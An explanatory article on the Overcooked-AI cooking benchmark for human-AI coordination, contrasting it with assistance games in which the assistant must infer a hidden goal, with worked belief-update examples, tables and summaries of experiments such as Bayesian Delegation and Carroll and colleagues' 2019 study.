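# Overcooked-AI as a test of coordination, and the variants that hide the goal from the assistant

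## The Overcooked-AI game and the definition of an assistance game

Overcooked-AI is a small two-player cooking game that researchers use to test whether an AI agent can work with a partner, especially a human one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) as a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players control chefs in a shared kitchen. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) counts it among the most widely used benchmarks for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner the agent never met in training.

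In the 2019 game Overcooked-AI, both players earn points for the same soups, and the agent trains on those points. An assistant in ordinary life must also find out what the person it helps wants. The assistance game is a formal model of that situation, in which only the human knows the goal. Several later versions of Overcooked-AI try to add a hidden goal.

### The kitchen

The game takes place on a grid. Some tiles are open floor, and the rest hold counters, pots, a serving area, and dispensers with an unlimited supply of onions and dishes. At every timestep each player chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile in front of the player. For example, the player can use it to take an onion from a dispenser or drop the onion into a pot.

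The game has one recipe. The players put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 timesteps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Both players get 20 points for each delivery, regardless of who did the work. Carroll and colleagues scored a team by its total over 400 timesteps. A single soup takes at least nine uses of "interact" (six to fetch and drop the onions, three to take a dish, fill it and hand it in) and a good deal of walking, so two players have a lot of work to divide and many ways to divide it badly.

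In the original Overcooked-AI, players can see the whole kitchen, but they cannot tell from it what their partner will do next. The agents trained by reinforcement learning received a lossless encoding of the game state as twenty grids the size of the kitchen, each marking one kind of fact, such as where the player stands, which way the player faces, or what lies on the counters. Only later redesigns, such as *OvercookedV2* (2025), restricted the field of view.

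How much coordination matters depends on the layout, the map of the kitchen. The 2019 experiments used five layouts, with separate agents trained for each. Cramped Room is a tight shared space where the players easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel between the bottom left and top right corners and can again get in each other's way. Asymmetric Advantages tests whether the players can choose a sensible division of labour, because one is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup.

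Forced Coordination eliminates collisions and makes the players depend on each other, since neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, each player could carry onions all the way around to the pot. It is more efficient to pass them across the counter, but this plan is not obvious and only works if the other player is there to take them.

The code has since expanded, and its documentation, *Overcooked-AI*, describes soups of up to three ingredients and layouts that a program can generate. The documentation still presents the game as a benchmark for "fully cooperative human-AI task performance".

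### Policies, payoffs and partners

The mathematical model for games of this kind is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so it doesn't matter how the kitchen got into that state. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every possible situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

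Carroll and colleagues use the multi-agent form, where the next state depends on the actions all the players take at once. Each player has an action set, and all players receive the same reward, which makes Overcooked-AI a common-payoff game. Because no player can gain at another's expense, two cooks who block each other in a corridor have a coordination problem rather than a conflict of interest.

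Most agents in this literature learn their policies through deep reinforcement learning. A neural network picks actions, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that those that led to more reward become more likely. The network needs a partner to train with, and in self-play that partner is a copy of itself, which is inexpensive to run and can play indefinitely. But two copies can develop habits that no human shares, a problem the 2019 experiments studied.

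Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so researchers often substitute a human proxy, a model that imitates human play. Carroll and colleagues recorded roughly sixteen games between pairs of people on each layout. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to predict a person's next action. One network served as a partner for agents during training, and the other stood in for the human at test time.

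The proxy is a rough substitute for a human player. It sometimes froze, so the team added a rule that made it act at random after three timesteps in the same position. Two copies played together about as well as average humans on three layouts, but much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Unlike people, the proxy does not learn during a game.

### The assistance game

Both players in Overcooked-AI want to make onion soup, and both know they share this goal. Suppose instead that the human wants one of several dishes and the assistant cannot see which.

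Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, formalised this as a "hidden-goal" Markov decision process. At the start of an episode, a person picks a goal from a finite set. The paper's first example is the set of dishes the person might want to cook. The assistant sees the state of the world and every action the person takes, but never the goal. The two share an objective, so they receive the same score. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already treated the user's unobserved goals as the hidden state in an earlier conference paper of the same title.

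They also tested it in a kitchen, five years before Overcooked-AI. The kitchen had eight recipes and two shelves with three ingredients each. The shelves had doors, and only one could be open at a time. Twelve graduate students cooked, and the assistant had to guess the dish from each student's actions so far. It could open doors, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake, but it could not pour, because pouring is irreversible.

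Under the better of two decision rules, the students took 1,175 actions to make dishes that would have needed 3,188 without help. The other rule tended to wait until one dish was far more likely than the rest, and it saved less: the students took 1,458 actions instead of 3,175. The assistant had the full list of recipes in advance, and there were only eight, but the cooking test did involve real people and a hidden goal.

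Two years later Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a more general game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit both papers with introducing the concept. The definition has these parts:

- a set S of world states;
- two action sets, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the assistant (the R is for "robot");
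- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where a reward parameter θ is whatever fixes what the human wants;
- one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players share;
- a prior P₀ over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

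Before the first move, the game draws a starting state and a value of θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ, but the assistant knows the prior, so it knows which goals are possible and how likely each one is. At every timestep, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. They share a single reward, calculated with the true θ.

θ can be as simple as the name of a dish. It can also be elaborate: Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a coding task, where θ might be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

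The policies are where the asymmetry enters. A human policy πᴴ takes in the history of play together with θ. An assistant policy πᴿ takes in the history alone, meaning the past states and both players' past actions. Rewards are not part of that history. If they were, the assistant could try things and read the goal off the scoreboard. A pair of policies is worth its expected discounted total of shared reward, which in the notation of Laidlaw and colleagues is

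J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where the expectation runs over the possible goals as well as over the course of play.

To infer the human's goal, the assistant needs to remember past actions as well as see the current state. Suppose a kitchen has onions and tomatoes, and the human is equally likely to want onion soup or tomato soup. The human steps towards the tomatoes, then steps back to let the assistant pass. The kitchen now looks the same as it did two timesteps earlier, so an assistant that looks only at the current state learns nothing about the goal. Suppose also that a person who wants tomato soup would take that first step nine times in ten, and a person who wants onion soup one time in ten. An assistant that remembers the step should then put the odds on tomato at nine to one.

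Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this running estimate is all the assistant needs to keep from the past, because there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. Forming that belief is harder than the example suggests. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which uses the same kind of game with players who take turns, points out that the update depends on the human's entire policy, so the assistant needs some way to get the example's nine-in-ten and one-in-ten figures.

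The two founding papers model the human differently. Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with a fixed way of acting that the assistant can learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person as a player who, like the assistant, chooses a policy based on the joint result. This gives the person a reason to teach. They can sometimes do better by accepting less reward from one action if the assistant learns more about the goal from it. For instance, they might fetch the ingredient that only the wanted dish contains before fetching nearer ones.

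Assistance games and Overcooked-AI both have a shared reward, but only an assistance game has a θ that just one player can see. The 2016 definition largely leaves out coordination, because its optimal pair of policies is the best the human and assistant could do if they could agree on everything before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a real system would also have to deal with coordination problems, and left the choice between equally good pairs of policies to future work.

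### Why the 2019 game fixes the reward

Carroll and colleagues say in their paper that they built the game because they wanted an environment in which coordination is hard and deep reinforcement learning works well, and nobody had designed the existing ones to make coordination difficult. Rohin Shah, the paper's second author, connected the game to assistance games separately in 2019, soon after the paper's release.

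Shah thought assistance games made sense as a general framework but were extremely hard to solve. Deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn a person's preferences and coordinate with that person at the same time, so attempts to scale up the whole problem end up using environments that involve little strategy. Shah proposed working on the parts separately. Other researchers were already studying preference learning, usually by reducing the problem to a single agent that learns from demonstrations or comparisons. The Overcooked work isolated coordination by assuming that the agent knows the true reward function.

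Shah also told his readers to take these points as rationalisations after the fact, so they are weak evidence about what the team had in mind when it designed the kitchen. But they accurately describe which half of the problem the kitchen poses.

Later evidence supports him on the difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a Minecraft-like world, where the human can see the plan of a house and the assistant cannot. They first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Carroll and colleagues had used. PPO easily learned to build houses from a known plan. When the plan was hidden and the partner was a simulated human, the basic PPO assistant built about 0 per cent of the house, and the simulated human needed around 200 actions with or without it. Tuning raised the assistant's share to about 7 per cent.

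Their explanation, which is close to Shah's, is that the network had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy feedback. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. It built about 27 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions to 158. So the obstacle Shah described was real, but it was at least partly due to the training methods of the time.

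When the agent is a neural network, "knows the reward" is shorthand for having been trained on it. The network contains no written rule for the reward and does not receive the reward as an input. Over millions of timesteps of training, the algorithm reinforced whatever led to points: 20 for a soup and, early on, small bonuses for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and lifting the soup out. The team reduced the bonuses to zero as training went on.

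The trained network maps an observation of the kitchen to an action, and the goal of delivering three-onion soups is built into that mapping. The scoring rule is the same at test time as in training. Because the partner's goal never varied, training did not push the network to represent other goals the partner might have. The network can still be badly wrong about which pot the partner is about to use.

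Overcooked-AI also assumes that the human player knows and shares the reward, but people do not always pursue it. When Carroll and colleagues paired their agents with people recruited online, many participants made little effort to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these players were trying to find out where the agent would fail, and removed their games before the main analysis. This is defensible in a study of coordination, because these players were not pursuing the shared reward. An assistant that did not know its partner's goal would have had to treat the same behaviour as evidence of that goal.

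## Three things an assistant may have to infer: the reward, the partner's plan and the partner's habits

A cook who turns away from a half-filled pot may want a different soup. She may also want the same soup and be fetching a dish while her partner adds the last onion, or she may just be someone who wanders. The assistant sees the same movement in each case, but its best response is to switch recipes in the first, fetch the onion in the second, and carry on while keeping out of her way in the third.

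The reward, the plan and the habits behind a partner's movements are separate unknowns, although researchers sometimes use "intention" for more than one of them. The reward defines success and stays the same for the whole game. The plan is the task the partner is doing now, and it can change several times while the players make one soup. Habits are regularities in how the partner plays, such as a favourite pot, a slow start or a tendency to leave onions on the counter for the other player.

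### One belief over goals and partners

An assistant can track goals and habits together with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let θ be the reward parameter, as before, and let k be the partner's type, a label for one way of playing. Let π_k(aᴴ | s, θ) be the probability that a partner of type k who wants θ takes action aᴴ in state s. After a history h, the assistant's belief is

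P(θ, k | h) ∝ P(θ, k) ∏ₜ π_k(aₜᴴ | sₜ, θ).

The prior P(θ, k) is the probability of each combination of goal and type before play starts. The product has one factor for every action the human has taken, and "∝" means that the results must be divided by their sum to add up to 1. The rules of the kitchen cancel out if they are the same for every θ and k. The formula also assumes that a partner's choice depends only on the current state, the goal and the type. If the partner learns during the game or adjusts to the assistant, the policy would have to depend on the history too.

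The tomato-soup example in the previous section had only one type of partner, who headed for the ingredient they wanted nine times in ten. One step towards the tomatoes raised the probability of tomato soup from 0.5 to 0.9. But a partner could also be a wanderer, who goes either way with equal probability whatever soup they want. If all four combinations of soup and partner type are equally likely at first, the same step raises the probability of tomato soup only to 0.7, because a wanderer might have taken it by chance.

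A second step towards the tomatoes brings the probability of tomato soup to 0.80 and that of a purposeful cook to 0.62. If the second step is towards the onions instead, the probability of tomato soup falls back to 0.5 and that of a wanderer rises to 0.74. The same actions are evidence about both the soup and the type of cook, and what the assistant learns about one depends on what it assumes about the other.

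Sometimes the assistant cannot separate a partner's reward from its habits by watching. Suppose a muddled cook, who heads for the wrong ingredient nine times in ten, takes the wanderer's place. A purposeful cook who wants tomato soup and a muddled cook who wants onion soup then behave identically. With even priors, the probability of tomato soup stays at 0.5 however long the assistant watches. The assistant can make progress only if its prior treats muddled cooks as rarer than purposeful ones, or if it has other evidence, such as the answer to a question it asks.

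Most work on assistance avoids this problem by supplying the type in advance. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes that earlier models, including those of Fern and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, could allow for a person's biases only if the designer already knew them. Its own assistant is uncertain about both, and holds a joint belief over the reward function θ and the biases k. It plans with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which compares actions by sampling possible futures.

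Overcooked-AI fixes θ and leaves k unknown. The basic assistance game leaves θ unknown, and researchers who solve one usually assume a single known k. A partner's private taste can belong to either θ or k. If a player likes carrying dishes but the shared score doesn't count this, the taste is part of k for the assistant's purposes. This distinction matters for methods such as hidden-utility self-play, which trains agents with partners who have their own tastes.

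### Helping a fixed human is a single-agent problem

Solving a whole assistance game means choosing a policy for the human as well as the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to reduce this problem to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. But *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the number of actions in that POMDP grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters.

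The growth comes from having to choose a human action for every possible θ. With Overcooked-AI's six actions and two possible dishes, there are 6² × 6 = 216 joint choices at every timestep. With eight dishes, there are 6⁸ × 6, or about ten million.

The 2018 paper also uses a cooking problem, in which the human knows the recipe and the robot does not. At each timestep, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right recipe and 0 otherwise. The robot can respond to the human's choices as they come, before it is sure of the recipe.

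Most of the difficulty of planning for two disappears if the human's policy is already given. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with the result, published in 2020 in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues call it an assistance POMDP. Its construction is short:

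- The state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but not θ, which stays the same for the whole episode.
- The actions are the assistant's own, so in Overcooked-AI there would be six of them however many dishes the human might want.
- The transition rule averages over what the human might do: P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), where the sum runs over the human's actions.
- The reward averages over the human's actions in the same way.
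- After each timestep, the assistant observes the new state and the action the human took.

The human is now part of the environment, like a pot that takes 20 timesteps to cook, except that the human's behaviour depends on θ and so carries information about it. If k is also unknown, the hidden part of the state can include both θ and k. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski reach a similar result for an AI that helps people with limited reasoning ability. They reduce the AI's problem to a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the decision-maker is also uncertain about its model of the world.

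When the human's policy is treated as fixed, it can include some teaching, but the human cannot choose to teach more in response to a particular assistant's attention. And if the assumed policy is wrong, an assistant that responds optimally to it may still work poorly with the actual person.

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah described the 2020 work and credited its underlying models to earlier papers. He contrasted assistance with a two-module system, in which one module estimates what people want and the other acts on that estimate. In an assistance POMDP, a single policy does both, and learning about θ is worthwhile only if it leads to better actions later.

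His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot answer questions. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. So it makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. The two-module system cannot produce this plan, because it has to finish learning before it starts to act.

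Even when the human's behavior is fixed, a hidden goal can make planning very hard. Fern and colleagues describe the problem as a set of ordinary Markov decision processes, one for each goal. The assistant is in one of them but can't see which. They proved that deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even when actions have perfectly predictable effects.

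In the hard cases in their proof, the human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues called these cases pathological compared with those realistic assistants face. A large set of goals is a more practical obstacle. An assistant can update a probability for each of eight recipes, but the building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so no program could go through them one by one.

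### What watching is worth when the goal is known

Now suppose that the assistant knows the goal, as an agent trained on the score of Overcooked-AI effectively does. In the belief formula, the prior puts all its weight on one value, θ₀. The consequences follow in a few steps:

1. For every other θ, the prior P(θ, k) is zero for every type k.
2. The formula multiplies that zero by the probabilities of the human's actions, and the result is still zero. So the probability of θ₀ is 1 before play starts and remains 1 whatever the human does.
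3. What is left is a belief about the partner: P(k | h) ∝ P(k) ∏ₜ π_k(aₜᴴ | sₜ, θ₀).
4. The assistant's expected reward from its next action aᴿ is Σₖ P(k | h) Σ π_k(aᴴ | s, θ₀) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ₀), where the inner sum runs over the human's actions. The belief about k affects how likely each human action is. It does not affect R, the value of what happens.

The same is true of later rewards. The assistant can learn nothing about what to aim for by watching the human, but watching can still be very useful for predicting what the human will do. If a partner always goes clockwise round the kitchen, an assistant that has noticed this can avoid many collisions.

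If the assistant also knows the partner's policy, it has nothing left to infer. Fern and colleagues note that the problem then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process over the assistant's actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) concludes that designers who know what the human wants can train the assistant by reinforcement learning with that objective as its reward, as Carroll and colleagues did.

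The argument requires the assistant to be certain of the reward, even if it is wrong. An assistant that assigns onion soup a probability of 1 cannot learn that its partner hates onions. If the partner keeps taking onions away from the pot, the assistant can only infer, under the formula, that the partner is an unusual type of onion-soup cook. It would have had to explain the people who obstructed the agents in the 2019 experiment the same way, whatever they wanted.

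### A two-dish example

An invented example shows the value of knowing the goal. An assistant has time to make 10 soups. The human wants either onion soup or tomato soup, and wants the same kind throughout. Each soup of that kind earns 20 points, and the other kind earns none. The assistant does not see the points until the end.

The assistant can start cooking at once, or it can wait to see which ingredient the human picks up first. Waiting takes as long as making one soup, and the ingredient indicates the right dish 90 per cent of the time.

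If the assistant knows the goal, it makes 10 correct soups at 20 points each and scores 200. If both dishes are equally likely and it guesses, it scores 200 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 100. If it watches first, it has time for only nine soups but picks the right dish nine times in ten. Its average is then 9 × 20 × 0.9 = 162, which is 62 points more than guessing.

The more confident the assistant already is about the dish, the less it gains from watching. If one dish has a prior probability of 0.95, guessing that dish gives an average of 190. Watching gives only 171, because the assistant makes one fewer soup and the evidence is too weak to change which soup it makes. Even if the human picks up the ingredient for the unlikely dish, the likely dish is still favoured by about two to one (0.95 × 0.1 against 0.05 × 0.9).

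| Prior probability of the likelier dish | Average score if it guesses | Average score if it watches first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 162 |
| 0.70 | 140 | 162 |
| 0.81 | 162 | 162 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 171 |
| 1.00 | 200 | 180 |

Watching the human is worthwhile only when the prior is below 0.81. In the bottom row, where the assistant already knows the goal, watching only loses a soup. An agent trained there would learn not to watch the human to infer the goal, however good it was at learning. It might still watch to avoid collisions, which the example leaves out.

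In an assistance game, the assistant is not allowed to see the points after each soup. If it were, it could ignore the human, make one soup at random and use the score to choose the right dish from then on. With an even prior, it would score 200 if the first guess was right and 180 if it was wrong, for an average of 190.

The other change is to how much the assistant loses by watching. It might be able to do something useful in the meantime, as the robot does with Alice's pie crust. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the plan, but adding the final decorations requires a lot. If the assistant lost nothing by watching in the soup example, watching would be worth 180 with an even prior and would help up to a prior of 0.9. Above that, a single pick never changes the decision. So a kitchen where the recipes share their early steps is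 an easier test of goal inference than one where the first ingredient commits the cook to one recipe.

Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score. With an even prior, the assistant that watches has an expected regret of 38 points relative to one that knows the goal. Fern and colleagues proved a general bound on regret for a restricted class of problems, in which the assistant earns a bonus each time it offers an action that the human finds useful.

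They showed that a short-sighted assistant's regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one goal is possible. The proof assumes that the human is competent and accepts every useful action, and that useless actions do no harm. The soup example violates the last assumption because making the wrong soup takes time.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study assistants that repeatedly face the same kind of problem. The human sees a state of the world that is hidden from the assistant, which sees only the human's actions. The paper defines "assistance regret" relative to the best joint policies in hindsight, which choose both players' actions with knowledge of the hidden state. A pair can therefore incur regret because the human's actions reveal too little or because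 the assistant misreads them.

### Cooks who infer each other's sub-tasks

Researchers have built cooks that infer intentions, which is an objection to saying that Overcooked leaves this inference out. One of the clearest examples is Bayesian Delegation, a method that Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Too many cooks*, a 2020 preprint. Its agents watch each other, form beliefs about what the others are doing and choose their own work accordingly. They use nearly the same formula as the one above.

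The researchers wrote their own kitchens, which are similar to those of Overcooked-AI. Agents chop tomatoes and lettuce at a knife station, put them on plates and deliver them. The three recipes are a plate of tomato, separate plates of tomato and lettuce, and a salad with both on one plate. The three kitchens differ in whether a row of counters leaves the room open, narrows the way through or cuts the room in two. The game ends when the agents deliver the order or after 100 timesteps.

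The program breaks each recipe into sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato or putting the chopped tomato on a plate, and gives them to every agent. The agents can see the whole kitchen, but they cannot communicate and do not know who will do which sub-task.

Bayesian Delegation treats this as a hidden allocation z, which assigns a sub-task to every agent. With two agents and two available sub-tasks there are four allocations, because the agents may split the work either way or both work on the same thing. An allocation gets a prior of zero if any of its sub-tasks cannot start yet. Otherwise its prior is higher the less time its sub-tasks should take. The agents set the priors afresh whenever they complete a sub-task or a new one becomes available. In between, they update:

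P(z | h) ∝ P(z) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, z), with P(a | s, z) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp(β Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)).

Here aᵢ is the action of agent i, and Qᵢ measures how good that action is for the sub-task that z assigns to agent i. The program computes Qᵢ by planning how to do the sub-task efficiently. It then works backwards from the observed action to the sub-task that would explain it, which is why the method is called inverse planning. The number β sets how much more probability the model gives to efficient actions. At zero, all actions are equally likely, and at very high values, the model allows for no mistakes.

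The paper sets β to 1.3 and the penalty for each move to 1.1. In an open room, a step away from the target wastes two moves, one to leave and one to come back, so under the model it is about 17 times less likely than a step towards the target. A few steps are therefore often enough to show which of two counters an agent is heading for.

Each agent then picks the most probable allocation and does its own part. If the others have different sub-tasks, it predicts their movements and plans around them. If another agent has the same sub-task, it works out what a single planner would have both of them do and carries out its own share, which can include passing food across a counter. The agents calculate the allocation from what an outside observer could see, without giving their own intentions special weight.

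Wang and colleagues compared this with four simpler agents, first in self-play, where all the agents in the kitchen were of the same kind. The results for two agents, averaged over all nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, were:

| Agent | What it leaves out | Timesteps | Share of sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | nothing | 35.3 | 0.98 |
| Fixed Beliefs | updating on what others do | 37.6 | 0.95 |
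| Uniform Priors | the head start for quick sub-tasks | 50.4 | 0.94 |
| Greedy | all thought of what others are doing | 71.1 | 0.57 |
| Divide and Conquer | sharing one sub-task | 71.6 | 0.61 |

Of the two agents in the top rows, Fixed Beliefs takes only about two timesteps longer, even though it never learns anything from its partner's behaviour. Most of the advantage over Uniform Priors therefore comes from the prior, which an agent can calculate from the kitchen and the recipe before anyone moves.

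Watching the partner matters more when the agents' plans can conflict in more ways. With three agents, the gap between Bayesian Delegation and Fixed Beliefs grows to about seven timesteps. Wang and colleagues also report that agents without learning had trouble making salad in the divided kitchen, because neither agent can do everything alone and the salad can be assembled in three different orders. If the two agents start on different orders, each can end up holding something the other needs, and neither puts it down.

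The second test paired agents of different kinds that had never played together. Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 timesteps across such pairings and Uniform Priors 48.8, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Bayesian Delegation mainly helped when its partner was weak. Two Greedy agents needed about 71 timesteps together, while a Greedy agent with a Bayesian Delegation partner needed about 59. But all of these partners were programs given the same recipe and sub-tasks.

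People took part only in the third test, as observers. The team recruited 60 participants online and kept the 45 whose answers to practice questions showed that they understood the task. These participants watched six scenes of two agents cooking and used sliders to rate how likely each agent was to be working on a given sub-task, alone or with the other agent. Each participant made 51 judgements. Their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the beliefs of Bayesian Delegation, compared with 0.69 for both Uniform Priors and Fixed Beliefs, 0.56 for Divide and Conquer and 0.17 for Greedy.

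The paper presents this as a match achieved without training on human data, but according to its appendix, the team chose β to fit the data from this same experiment. Fitting one parameter is much less than training a network on human play, but it means the correlation is not a pure prediction. More importantly for assistance, every page of the experiment displayed the recipe and the tasks it required, so participants inferred who was doing what but were not asked to infer which dish the agents were making.

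An observer can know a partner's plan so far without knowing the goal. For example, if an agent chops a tomato and puts it on a plate, the observer can be certain about both sub-tasks and still not know which dish was ordered, because all three recipes allow these steps. In the salad, the lettuce can go on the plate afterwards.

The mistakes also have different consequences. If a Bayesian Delegation agent misjudges who is chopping the lettuce, it and its partner may get in each other's way and lose time, but they still deliver the right dish. An assistant that misjudges the recipe may deliver a dish promptly and receive no reward, as happens when the assistant in the two-dish example guesses wrong.

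The objection is right that inverse planning works for any hidden aim whose efficient pursuit a program can calculate, including a recipe. To adapt Bayesian Delegation, one could hide the order from one agent and have that agent keep beliefs over pairs of recipe and allocation. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method might help align agents' goals with people's. Their experiments don't test this, because every cook always knows the recipe, even though it changes between games.

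In other Overcooked research, "intention" can mean something narrower than a sub-task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a network to predict an AI agent's next few moves from recordings of its play. They showed the human partner these predictions as arrows on the kitchen floor, and teams scored better with this help. Both players already knew that they were making three-onion soup, so the human learned only which way the agent was about to go.

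## Why the original kitchen is hard: adapting to a partner, and the dispute over what that measures

Two cooks who both want to make onion soup can still end up making very little. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues were the first to show experimentally how badly a trained agent can do in this kitchen with an unfamiliar partner.

Programs trained by self-play had beaten human experts at Go without training against humans. Carroll and colleagues thought this worked because one player's loss in a competitive game is the other's gain, so a human mistake can only help the program. They use two small game trees to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive tree, the agent picks a branch where it expects 3 points, the human errs, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, where both players get the same score, the agent picks a branch worth 8 points if the human replies well, but the human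 errs and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

### The 2019 experiments

Three of the agents in the study used no human data. The first was a PPO agent trained in self-play. The second came from population-based training, which trains a group of networks in pairs and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best that have slightly different training settings. The third was a planner that worked out the best joint plan, carried out its own first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner had done.

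Carroll and colleagues compared these with a PPO agent trained with a behaviour clone, one of their two networks that imitate human play. They treated the clone as part of the kitchen, as in the reduction to a single-agent problem, with the reward already known. Training worked best when the agent started in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone.

Each agent then played with the second clone, the human proxy. The self-play and population-trained agents had scored very well with partners like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the first clone, which only imitates people. The PPO agent trained with the first clone did much better.

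A low score with the proxy could mean that the proxy plays badly. To check, the team trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy, the same partner it would be tested with. The gold standard and the proxy scored less than two self-play agents together, which gives an idea of how much the proxy's mistakes lower the score. But self-play agents scored well below the gold standard when paired with the proxy, so those mistakes explain only part of their drop. The agent trained with the first clone came closer to the gold standard, but it still lacked accurate knowledge of the second clone, the proxy.

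The planner was slow to run, so the team could test it on only two layouts. It also did well when paired with itself and badly with the proxy, apparently because it planned for an efficient partner and the proxy was much slower. A planner given the proxy's policy did better. But a planner that used the first clone to predict the second got stuck in loops, so a human model that is only somewhat wrong can still hurt performance a lot.

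The team also recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one of the three learned agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both others on three layouts and about the same as the better of them on the other two. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would readily produce, found a significant effect of agent type (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). The 224 degrees of freedom imply that the test counted several games by the same person as separate observations, so the result may look more certain than it is.

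The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people were learning to work around the agents. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-trained agents kept to one route for delivering soup, even if the human was standing in it. People could learn to keep clear, but the proxy couldn't. An agent's score with a real person therefore partly measures how well the person adapts to the agent.

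### What the agents got wrong

The researchers report several failures as informal observations. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human was filling the bottom one.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents expected everyone to go round the kitchen in the same direction for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the two players kept colliding until the human gave way. The agent trained with the clone was more flexible. When carrying a plate to a finished soup, it took the shorter path even if the human was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the human's route.

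In each of these cases, the human and the agent wanted the same soup. The agent needed to know which pot the human was about to fill or which way they were about to walk. These are facts about the partner's plan and habits, not about θ.

Even the flexible agent adapted only in a limited way. Its network had no memory and chose each action from the current state of the kitchen, so it could respond to a human who was blocking the clockwise route but couldn't learn during a game that this human always goes clockwise. It never formed anything like the belief P(k | h) about its partner's type. Carroll and colleagues left that kind of learning to future work, and suggested giving the agent several human models and letting it pick the most likely one as it plays.

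### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions?

If an agent without memory can do well by reacting sensibly to the current state, a simpler explanation for the self-play agents' failures may be that they had never seen the states a new partner got them into.

Carroll and colleagues themselves considered that the benefit of training with a cloned human might come from variety, whether or not the clone resembles a person. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it sees more of the kitchen. They thought this explanation unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it hadn't helped. And a planner can calculate what to do from any state, yet it still did badly with the proxy. Still, they accepted that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

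In 2025, *OvercookedV2* tested this using cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately. Agents usually score lower in cross-play than in self-play, and researchers often take the gap as a sign that the agents have learned incompatible conventions, such as going clockwise when the partner goes anticlockwise. *OvercookedV2* pointed out that a gap can appear even when the agents have no convention to agree on.

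Their example is a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always guess correctly, whichever button Alice prefers, because even-numbered bulbs mean cat and odd-numbered bulbs mean dog.

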